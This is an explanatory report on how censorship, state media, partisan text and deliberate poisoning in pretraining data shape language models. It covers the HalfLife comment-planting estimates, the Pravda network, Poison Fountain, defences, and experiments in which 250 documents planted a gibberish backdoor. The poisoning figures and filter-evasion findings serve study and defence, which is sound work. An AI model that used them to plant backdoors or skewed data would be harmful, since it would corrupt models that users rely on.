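Most of the results match what Chinese propaganda would suggest, but the differences for freedom and collective action are clear only on the words about stability and chaos. The last row is inconsistent, and Yang and Roberts think this is because Baidu Baike contains too little about dissidents for their names to acquire any clear association. Although Wikipedia is much smaller, it had more pages than Baidu Baike linking to 12 of the 18 people they checked.

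Yang and Roberts found that the slant carried over when they trained programs to classify news headlines as positive or negative. They used the same labelled headlines and changed only whether the embeddings came from Baidu Baike or Wikipedia. With the best program, overall accuracy was 82.8% for Baidu Baike and 81.6% for Wikipedia, so an ordinary accuracy test would have favoured the censored source. But the programs that used Baidu Baike erred more towards negative ratings for headlines about freedom and collective action, and more towards positive ratings for headlines about people the party praises. The gap on freedom was about two thirds smaller with the best program than with the simplest one, so better models may partly correct for the slant.

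Yang and Roberts couldn't isolate the effect of censorship because the two encyclopedias also have different contributors, who know different things and choose different subjects. Censorship also influences who contributes, and there is no uncensored version of Baidu Baike to compare against.

### State media in the pretraining data

Text that a government has written is a separate problem from text it has removed. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for government-written text in CulturaX, an open multilingual training dataset. According to a summary by Blueprint for Free Speech, *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, they started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party. They then looked for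 documents that shared distinctive five-word sequences with those articles.

About 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the dataset, matched state media. Among documents that mention China's political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

To test the effect, the researchers further pretrained Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, on state-scripted news. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The researchers' companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, reports that state-controlled news without a script and ordinary text from CulturaX also made the model more favourable, though less so, which means part of the effect did not come from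 state scripts. The model was also trained on the extra documents last, and the same number scattered through a full pretraining run might have had less influence.

Evidence from commercial models fits this account. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, the models completed it correctly 3 to 10% of the time, at least as often as ordinary web phrases. When nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, they rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models' answers in a country's own language were also more favourable to its government where the press was less free.

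That last result is a correlation, and people in those countries may simply write differently about their governments. The researchers say in an article for Good Authority that none of their studies could prove the claim on its own. Fortune (2026) also points out that there is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models. State media could enter those models' training data through ordinary web crawls.

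A political filter could reduce or increase state media's influence on a model. Suppose that 24% of the documents about China's leaders come from state media, and that a filter removes half of the other documents because they contain criticism or banned names. State media would then make up 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.38), or about 39%, of the remaining documents. Removing all writing about politics would avoid this increase, but the model would then lack the knowledge to pass the national standard's questions on China's history and government.

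Removing state-approved text directly would require a classifier that recognises it. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes one that distinguished sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text with 91% accuracy. If it missed 9% of the state-media documents in CulturaX and wrongly flagged 9% of the other Chinese documents, only about 14% of the Chinese documents it flagged would be state media. Among documents about political leaders, where state media are far more common, that share could be as high as 76%. A developer would therefore do better to sort the corpus by topic first and run the classifier only on the political part.

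## An audit of political text in an open corpus

Chinese developers don't publish how much political text their filters remove, and outsiders can't measure it without the data. The Allen Institute for AI did release the full training corpus of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues searched that corpus for left- and right-leaning text in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), then checked whether the model's answers lean the same way.

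### How much of the text leans left or right

The institute pretrained OLMo 2 mainly on Dolma, a 22.4-terabyte collection of web documents, and then on Dolmino, a smaller collection with stricter quality filtering. It then post-trained the model on two much smaller datasets: example conversations (SFT-mix) and data on which answers people prefer (DPO-mix).

Ceron and colleagues couldn't process all of Dolma, so they used reservoir sampling. The program keeps the first *N* documents it reads. After that, it keeps the *k*th document with probability *N*/*k*, and each new document it keeps replaces a randomly chosen one from the sample. This gives every document the same chance of selection. The researchers left out code and non-English text. With samples this large, chance shifts the shares below by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

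A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then labelled each document as left, right or neutral, using a prompt that listed partisan terms, agreement with progressive or conservative policies, and one-sidedness as factors to consider. "Neutral" covered both documents with no political content and political documents with no clear leaning, so the report on the tram vote would count as neutral. The table therefore shows how much text leans left or right, which is less than the total amount of political text.

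| Dataset | Stage | Documents | Left | Right | Left or right | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Pretraining | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 5.8% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | Late pretraining | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 7.0% | 3.1 |
| SFT-mix | Post-training | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 1.6% | 11.8 |
| DPO-mix | Post-training | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 2.1% | 6.3 |

Blogs supplied the most political documents in pretraining. Among the top 25 sources in Dolma, they accounted for 17% of right-leaning documents and 12% of left-leaning ones. News outlets, led by The Guardian and HuffPost on the left, accounted for 11% of left-leaning documents and 7% of right-leaning ones. In Dolmino, news outlets supplied only 1% of right-leaning documents. Almost all the rest came from blogs and sites such as Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. Strict quality filtering may have contributed,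 though Dolmino also draws on different sources.

### How far to trust the labels

The researchers tested the classifier on 4,434 American news articles that people had labelled individually. The classifier labelled 75% of the articles correctly, and it identified 66% of the left-leaning articles and 66% of the right-leaning ones. It seldom confused left with right, but it labelled 14.1% of neutral articles as left and 5.5% as right.

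Those last two figures matter a lot because most of the corpus is neutral. At those rates, the classifier would label about 2.6 documents "left" for every one it labeled "right" in a corpus with no political leaning, close to the ratio of 2.8 in Dolma. It must make fewer mistakes on ordinary web pages than on news, or it would have flagged almost a fifth of Dolma. But even a 2% error rate on neutral pages would account for about a third of the documents it flagged. The classifier also scored 82% on documents from the pretraining data, but that test included only left-leaning and right-leaning documents, so it couldn't measure how often the classifier flags neutral ones.

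A later version of the paper provides better evidence of a left lean by counting documents from news outlets with a known leaning. The Dolma sample contained 2,624 documents from left-leaning outlets and 486 from right-leaning ones, but in the paper's weighted comparison the left's share is only 59%. It therefore seems fairly certain that the pretraining data leans left, but the size of the lean seems uncertain.

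### Comparing the data with the model's answers

To measure the model's views, Ceron and colleagues asked it to agree or disagree with statements from European voting-advice websites, which match voters with parties. They grouped the statements into eight policy issues. Another classifier judged whether each left-leaning or right-leaning document supported or opposed the same policies. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the dataset's stance is

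$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

In Dolma, 12% of these documents supported more environmental protection and 1% opposed it, which gives a stance score of about 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Across the eight issues, the stances in Dolma had a correlation of 0.88 with the pretrained model's answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between the stances in DPO-mix and the answers of the model trained on it was 0.93. An earlier version of the paper covered only OLMo 2 and reported an average correlation of 0.90. The later version added Falcon 2 (0.82) and Pythia (0.63, not statistically significant), and the average fell to 0.87.

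Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.88 runs from roughly 0.46 to 0.98. The labels used to calculate it are also uncertain, because the second classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 65% across topics. Its scores ranged from 53% on law and order to 83% on migration.

The correlation was already high after pretraining, so the researchers think OLMo 2 acquired its political leaning at that stage. They suggest that developers could reduce such leanings by removing heavily politicised text, but acknowledge that they found only correlations.

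There are reasons to doubt that removing political documents would change a model's political stances. The stances expressed in different web corpora are very similar. Those in Dolma correlate at 0.99 with those in the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia. OLMo 2's answers must therefore correlate at 0.80 or more with the stances in the Pile, which its developers didn't use. A high correlation is poor evidence that a particular set of documents shaped the model. On foreign policy, Dolma's documents were evenly split, yet OLMo 2 favoured an open policy. A model could also come to support environmental protection from neutral explanations of climate change, which the filter would keep.

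Under the stance formula, a filter that removed two thirds of the documents on each side would leave every stance in the data unchanged. If a model's views depend on the balance of opinion in its data, such a filter would not change them. It could help if the amount of one-sided text matters, but only retraining a model could show whether it does.

### Adding partisan text to a model

An older experiment did change the data, but by adding text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues further pretrained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora: left, centre and right text from news sites and from Reddit. They first removed potentially hateful text to avoid creating hateful models. They measured each model's views with the political compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to give a social and an economic score,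 each between −10 and 10.

Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's political leaning. The largest shift highlighted was in RoBERTa, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale (lower is more liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news changed it by 0.64. More partisan text and more passes over it didn't push the model to either extreme.

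The researchers then fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. On one hate-speech dataset, the four partisan versions all scored within half a point of the original's 88.7%, but their results differed by target. The models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were better when the targets were white. On misinformation, each side's models were stricter with the other side's media. Overall accuracy on misinformation also fell, from 88.8% to 86.0% for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts.

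This is good evidence that partisan text can change a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about filtering, because the models were trained on the partisan text last, as in the state-media experiment on Llama 2, and removing scattered documents may have a smaller effect. Developers also often use small models like these as toxicity classifiers to filter training data, and a classifier with a political leaning could unintentionally remove more of one side's text.

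### What a political filter would have to decide

The broadest option, removing all writing about politics, would delete the tram report, election results, court judgments, parliamentary debates and much history. A model trained on the rest would probably know less about how a bill becomes law or why a war began. The filter could also remove text about science and religion, because climate change was a common topic among the left-leaning and right-leaning documents in all four OLMo 2 datasets, and Christianity was common in the pretraining data.

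A developer could remove only one-sided text and keep neutral accounts of the same subjects, but this is hard to do. As a filter on the news articles in their test, Ceron and colleagues' classifier would have deleted about a fifth of the neutral ones and kept roughly 30% of those that took a side. It also takes about 24 hours to process 100,000 documents on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 9.8 billion documents left after Olmo 3's deduplication would take about 270 years. The smaller classifiers the researchers tried scored about 15 points lower.

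Blocking partisan websites would take much less work, but an outlet's leaning doesn't reliably predict the leaning of a single article. When Ceron and colleagues trained a small classifier on Feng and colleagues' corpora, with the news grouped by outlet, it did poorly on articles that people had labelled individually.

The narrowest option is to remove only extreme text, which requires distinguishing extreme views from moderate ones. On one set of speeches from the US Congress, the classifier labeled 35% of the moderate-right speeches as extreme. This filter could also make the corpus more lopsided. Ceron and colleagues describe the corpus's right-leaning sources as more extreme than its left-leaning ones, so the filter would probably remove a larger share of the right-leaning text.

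All these filters need a definition of neutral text. The researchers concede that centrism is itself an ideology and that "neutral" writing is never entirely neutral. When two people labelled the policies that documents supported, their agreement averaged 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. It was 0.81 for migration but 0.39 for liberal economic policy. The categories also vary by country. Feng and colleagues warn that the political compass test focuses on Western debates, so a filter built around American parties might make little sense for Indian or Brazilian politics.

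### Balancing or documenting the data instead

Feng and colleagues are wary of filtering because it risks "censorship and exclusion from political participation". They prefer to keep a range of opinions and combine models with different political leanings. Their combined model detected misinformation with 90.9% accuracy, against 88.6% for the best partisan model. But combining several models often improves accuracy whatever their leanings, so political variety may not explain the whole gain.

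A developer could also balance the corpus itself. In the Dolma sample, that would mean dropping 64% of the left-leaning documents or using each right-leaning one almost three times. Repeating documents keeps more text, but in Dolmino it would also give more weight to creationist websites. Equal numbers aren't necessarily fair or accurate. If most of the documents on one side of a factual question are wrong, giving both sides equal weight makes the training data worse.

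Ceron and colleagues also want developers to document the political content of their data and explain their filtering choices. This takes far less computation than filtering, since labelling a sample of 300,000 documents takes about three days on one processor. Documentation doesn't change the model, and the published shares of political text would contain the classifier's errors. But those errors wouldn't cause any text to be deleted, and other researchers could check them. Documentation is easier to defend than filtering until someone shows by retraining that a political filter makes a model more neutral.

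### US rules on neutrality in purchased models

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump issued in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The order doesn't limit political text in training data or require developers to filter it.

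*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must ask sellers for summary documents about the model, the system or the data, so a seller may be able to comply without describing its corpus. Agencies may also ask what the developer did in pretraining that affects factual accuracy, and whether it changed the model to satisfy a foreign government's rules. The answer to the second question could reveal filtering done to meet China's national standard. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

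In June 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, proposed a contract clause against introducing partisan judgments into outputs. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the draft listed "training data selection" among the methods that contractors must not use to do this. A filter that deliberately removed one side's writing could have broken that rule.

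GSA dropped most of this language from the final clause, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The word "train" could cover the choice of data, but the government tests the model, including for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause also gives developers a small reason to publish their data, because contractors don't have to pass some foreign-control requirements down to subcontractors for models with public training data, code and weights.

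The Pentagon issued its own guidance a day later. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that list the documents sellers need to provide as evidence of compliance. Officials can adapt the wording to each purchase, but compliance with the White House directives is mandatory.

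## Planted web content and what ordinary filters remove

People probably wrote most of the political text in OLMo 2's corpus for human readers. Others publish text hoping that a model will train on it, but they have to get it onto the web, into a crawl and past a developer's filters. In an analysis called HalfLife, Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in public comments would get that far.

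### From a comment to the corpus

HalfLife multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The added text is captured if it remains after a crawler copies the page and a program extracts the plain text. Each probability is calculated only over the pages that passed the previous step.

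The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl and found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments in the stored copies, not on the live websites, with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction tool and filters from Olmo 3.

| Step | Share that gets through | Share of all crawled pages left |
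|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the rules about form | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the comments that survived extraction. Deduplication made no difference.

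Much of the loss occurs regardless of the comment's content, because most pages have no comments and the language filters mainly remove pages that aren't in English. An attacker who chose English pages with comments would avoid most of that loss and get roughly one comment in ten into the corpus. This attacker would need about 2,600 comments to plant 250 documents, the number that was enough for a backdoor in the experiment mentioned earlier. An attacker who chose pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts.

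The 0.13% is also a share of crawled pages, not of the finished corpus, and the filters remove most clean pages too. If an attacker commented on every page with a comment system, and those pages passed the filters as often as others, about 2.4% of the documents in the corpus would contain planted text. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus.

A real attacker would have less success than this estimate suggests, because many sites block automated posting and moderators delete spam, neither of which the simulation could measure. Only about 23% of the pages with comments in the study let people post without an account. The estimate also covers a single pipeline, and large AI companies may crawl and filter differently.

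### Why quality filters miss planted comments

The filters score whole documents. If the report on the tram vote is 700 words long, the comment with the wrong date for the depot adds about 5% to its length, so the journalist's prose largely determines the score. This is probably why planting comments made no significant difference to the pass rate in the simulation by Graf and colleagues, where 7.2% of pages passed the filters with their original comments and 5.5% with planted ones. The rules and language filters together passed about 12% of the pages with planted comments, close to the 15% of Olmo 3's whole pool that passed similar steps.

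The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, telling it each time which ones had passed the filters. The share that passed didn't rise significantly, probably because the surrounding page mattered more than the comment's wording. One page containing an absurd claim about gravity scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

Planting text in adverts on other people's pages fails at the extraction step. Advertising networks fill their slots with JavaScript, code that runs only when a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl stores pages without running it. Among more than a million advertising slots on stored pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advert. When the researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but the adverts usually sat in separate frames whose contents the browser keeps apart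 from the page. The little text that appeared in the page itself was stray code or automatic suggestions from Google, not text written by advertisers.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which affects planted text more than the filters do. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase four kinds of poisoned documents, roughly 250 to 300 of each. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetitions in 1.0%. A made-up trigger word survived in 6.7%, but the harmful answers that came with it survived in 70%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting could therefore disable many backdoors that rely on an odd trigger, but it would keep most false claims and might make them read better.

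### What planted text does to a model

To test whether the planted text had any effect, the researchers pretrained models of five sizes on ordinary web text plus text that favoured one company over a rival. The pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They wrote 60 questions and answers for each pair, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing. The planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens.

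They then compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference overall, and models trained on clean data scored 52 to 55%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added.

| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted | 0.1% planted, after fine-tuning |
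|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, one planted token in 100,000 moved the largest model by 11 points. Larger models look more vulnerable at that rate, but the researchers also gave them more training text in proportion to their size, so the largest model received 20 times as much planted text as the smallest.

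Fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples weakened the preference, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift at the highest poison rate, and the two largest kept less than 15%. With only 60 test questions in total, differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

The figures in the table come from text laid out as a chat transcript, which a filter could easily find. When the researchers removed the labels and planted plain paragraphs, which would be hardest to filter, the models shifted almost as much before fine-tuning. This format had the least lasting effect on the two largest models, whose shift was close to zero after fine-tuning.

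This may not hold for backdoors. Researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of up to 4 billion parameters, according to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and larger models were more affected. The largest produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of triggered prompts, but the researchers counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. A success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to give that figure. A backdoor may last longer than an open preference because ordinary fine-tuning examples rarely contain the trigger.

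Shifting a preference would also take a much bigger campaign than planting 250 documents, if the effect depends on the poisoned share of tokens. In a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, about the smallest that Cai and colleagues used for InternLM2, 0.001% is 20 million tokens, or about 400,000 comments of 50 tokens each. If one comment in ten got through, an attacker would have to post about 4 million.

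### The Pravda network

At least one real campaign has published on that scale. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. It published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, told Axios that the network only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (*Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the sites seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

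A month later, NewsGuard tested the idea by asking ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers, according to Heise's *Poisoning training data*. NewsGuard described both training data and live web search as targets, but you can't tell from a chatbot's answer alone which of them the story came from.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal on misinformation, disputes NewsGuard's conclusion. It criticises the company for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers that had flagged a story as false. For the study, researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating each several times from two cities. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

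Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that reliable media hadn't covered. The researchers think the chatbots searched the web and used the Pravda stories because they found little else, a gap the researchers call a data void. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites should have turned up across all kinds of prompts. I doubt this follows, because planted training text should also have the most influence on subjects where the training data contains little else.

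The links are better evidence for live search than for training, since a chatbot that cites a page has usually just retrieved it. A fast response to new content also suggests live search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who put an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters on a personal website. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours, much too soon for anyone to have trained a model on it. A training filter can't prevent this, but a company can block the site in its search tool.

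The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched training data for the network's articles. Its report, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), says that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single release of Common Crawl has roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up only 0.002% of it. Developers' filters would remove some of them. Deduplication should be fairly effective against a network that republishes other people's articles, unless the network rewrites or translates them first.

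DFRLab couldn't test whether these pages had influenced a model, because the largest suitable open model, Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared. When the lab gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, the model completed the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site in another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, even though nearly 10,000 of the site's pages had been archived.

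These results show that some propaganda reaches training data, though not everything that is archived does. They are weaker evidence about the views a model expresses. A model can reproduce an article without agreeing with it in other answers, and text that it can't reproduce can still affect what it says. DFRLab expects the Pravda articles to skew future models' answers on Russian foreign policy, but so far this is a prediction.

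Some planted content also stays out of training data by technical accident. Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media, built its pages with JavaScript, so Common Crawl archived them without their content. Common Crawl misses adverts for the same reason. Press releases hosted on Glassbridge domains didn't need JavaScript, and Llama reproduced one of them almost word for word.

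### Poison Fountain

Opponents of AI have also tried to plant bad training data. Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers that follow the links find what the project calls "a practically endless stream of poisoned training data". According to Futurism, an anonymous insider said that the project's members work for major US AI companies and that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's stated aim is to damage AI systems because it considers them a threat to humanity.

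The data seems able to get past filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of the project's code samples. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed the public filters from StarCoder2, an open code model, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Crawler traps lure crawlers into endless generated pages, and a trivial change in punctuation raised the share of their text that passed filters from 16.4% to 91.9%.

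Little of this material has turned up in real datasets. The researchers found 564 documents in Common Crawl from three Poison Fountain and trap addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One trap page had reached FineWeb, an open pretraining corpus.

No published experiment seems to have shown that Poison Fountain makes a model worse, and there is some reason to expect its effect to be small. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, note that large models tolerate a lot of random error, while a tiny amount of targeted poison can cause specific mistakes. Poison Fountain's assorted bugs are closer to random error. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a similar movement apparently got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that President Trump had died of rabies, but an error in a search summary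 isn't evidence of an effect on training.

### Trusted lists and blocklists

Ordinary filters don't check who wrote a text, so a developer may want separate controls on where text comes from. The strictest control, training only on trusted sources, would exclude most of the available data, since Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3's corpus. Carlini and colleagues consider any choice of trusted domains "ad-hoc at best". Trusted sites can also carry text from strangers, since a newspaper may publish readers' comments and almost anyone can edit Wikipedia.

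A blocklist removes less text. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and its developers believe they were the first to filter training data for Russian state propaganda. But a network can register new domains faster than people list them, and its stories spread to other sites. Lawfare describes how false stories saturate fringe outlets and then reach chatbots through sites that repeat them. The TildeOpen developers also filtered their Russian text by topic, which can catch material from sites not on the list.

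As with partisan news outlets, a page's address is only a rough guide to its content. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of 2,183 search results in nine languages, criticises the shortcut of labelling propaganda by its source. People labelled each document by whether it supported a particular Russian narrative, so football results on a propaganda site wouldn't be labelled as supporting one.

Blocking state media outlets can remove a substantial share of the training data in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text in the FineWeb corpora. But keeping all of it would give governments a large influence over the model's Uyghur training data.

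Blocklists don't help with planted comments, which appear on sites that nobody would block. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during extraction or filtering them separately from the article. This would delete the false date for the tram depot and leave the report intact, but on a discussion forum the users' posts are the main content. A developer could also give less weight to pages that accept comments without an account, or compare copies from different crawls and flag newly added text. Comparing copies would produce many false positives, because most new comments are genuine. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast people post. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could have a wide effect.

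### File hashes and snapshot timing

Carlini and colleagues studied a different problem, in which content changes after someone checks it but before a developer copies it. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different images. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets, each with hundreds of millions of images, for $60. They looked for signs that anyone had done this and found none.

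They propose publishing a cryptographic hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The user's software computes the hash of each download and discards any file whose hash doesn't match the published one. The maintainers of six of the datasets they examined adopted this defence.

However, harmless changes also alter the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites had changed the other 1.8 million, for example by resizing or recompressing them, and a strict check would discard them all. Looser fingerprints tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them. Hashes also show only that a file is unchanged, so a page poisoned before its first download would pass.

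Most developers use Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which a program makes by copying articles in a predictable order. Someone could add a false statement to an article shortly before the program copies it, and the statement would remain in the snapshot even if an editor removed it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without editing anything, that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way if there were no account bans or limits on editing. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

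One defence is to copy the articles in random order. If editors take a time Δ to find a bad edit and the snapshot takes a time *T*, the share of articles protected against a randomly timed edit is roughly

$$1-\frac{\Delta}{T}$$

If Wikipedia captured articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors took an average of 2.5 hours to review an edit, they would reverse about 90% of malicious edits before the snapshot reached them. Wikipedia could also hold the snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that extending the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors reverse from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot. Both defences work less well on articles that few people watch and in languages with few editors. Neither removes false statements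 that editors miss, such as a plausible wrong date.

Common Crawl can't easily use either method, because it has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to review changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead accept a piece of information only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to plant the same claim on many sites, as the Pravda network already does with its stories. The rule would also discard true information that only one site had published, including much local news.

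## The experiment in which 250 documents were enough

How good a filter must be depends on how much poisoned data it takes to change a model. Researchers used to measure this as a share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents was a much better measure, and that 250 were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every model size they tried. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

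### Poison as a share of the data

A year earlier, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first experiments on whether poisoned pretraining data still affects a model after clean post-training. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, and then turned the models into chatbots. They tested four planted behaviours separately.

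| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Measurable after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Yes |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Yes |

The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, working on up to 100% of triggered prompts. It still worked when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens.

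All these models trained on the same amount of text, so the results couldn't show whether the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned documents or their number. If the share mattered, an attacker would have to plant more text whenever developers enlarged their training data, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

### The same poison in larger corpora

Souly and colleagues separated the two by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the amount of clean text grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. The smallest model normally trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual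 amount of text, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers chose this behavior partly because they could measure it without post-training the model. They had the model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish is hard to predict, so its perplexity is high. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had clearly deteriorated.

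With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at all four sizes. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the corpus, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many documents as the smallest.

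Anthropic's published charts show the backdoor appearing after a model had read roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of the size of its corpus. The threshold therefore seems to lie in that range, but the researchers tested no totals between 100 and 250.

The researchers got a similar result with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on, but it took more samples when they were packed closely together. When the researchers filled whole training batches with poisoned samples, the backdoor took about four batches, or roughly 4,000 samples, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply to every backdoor.

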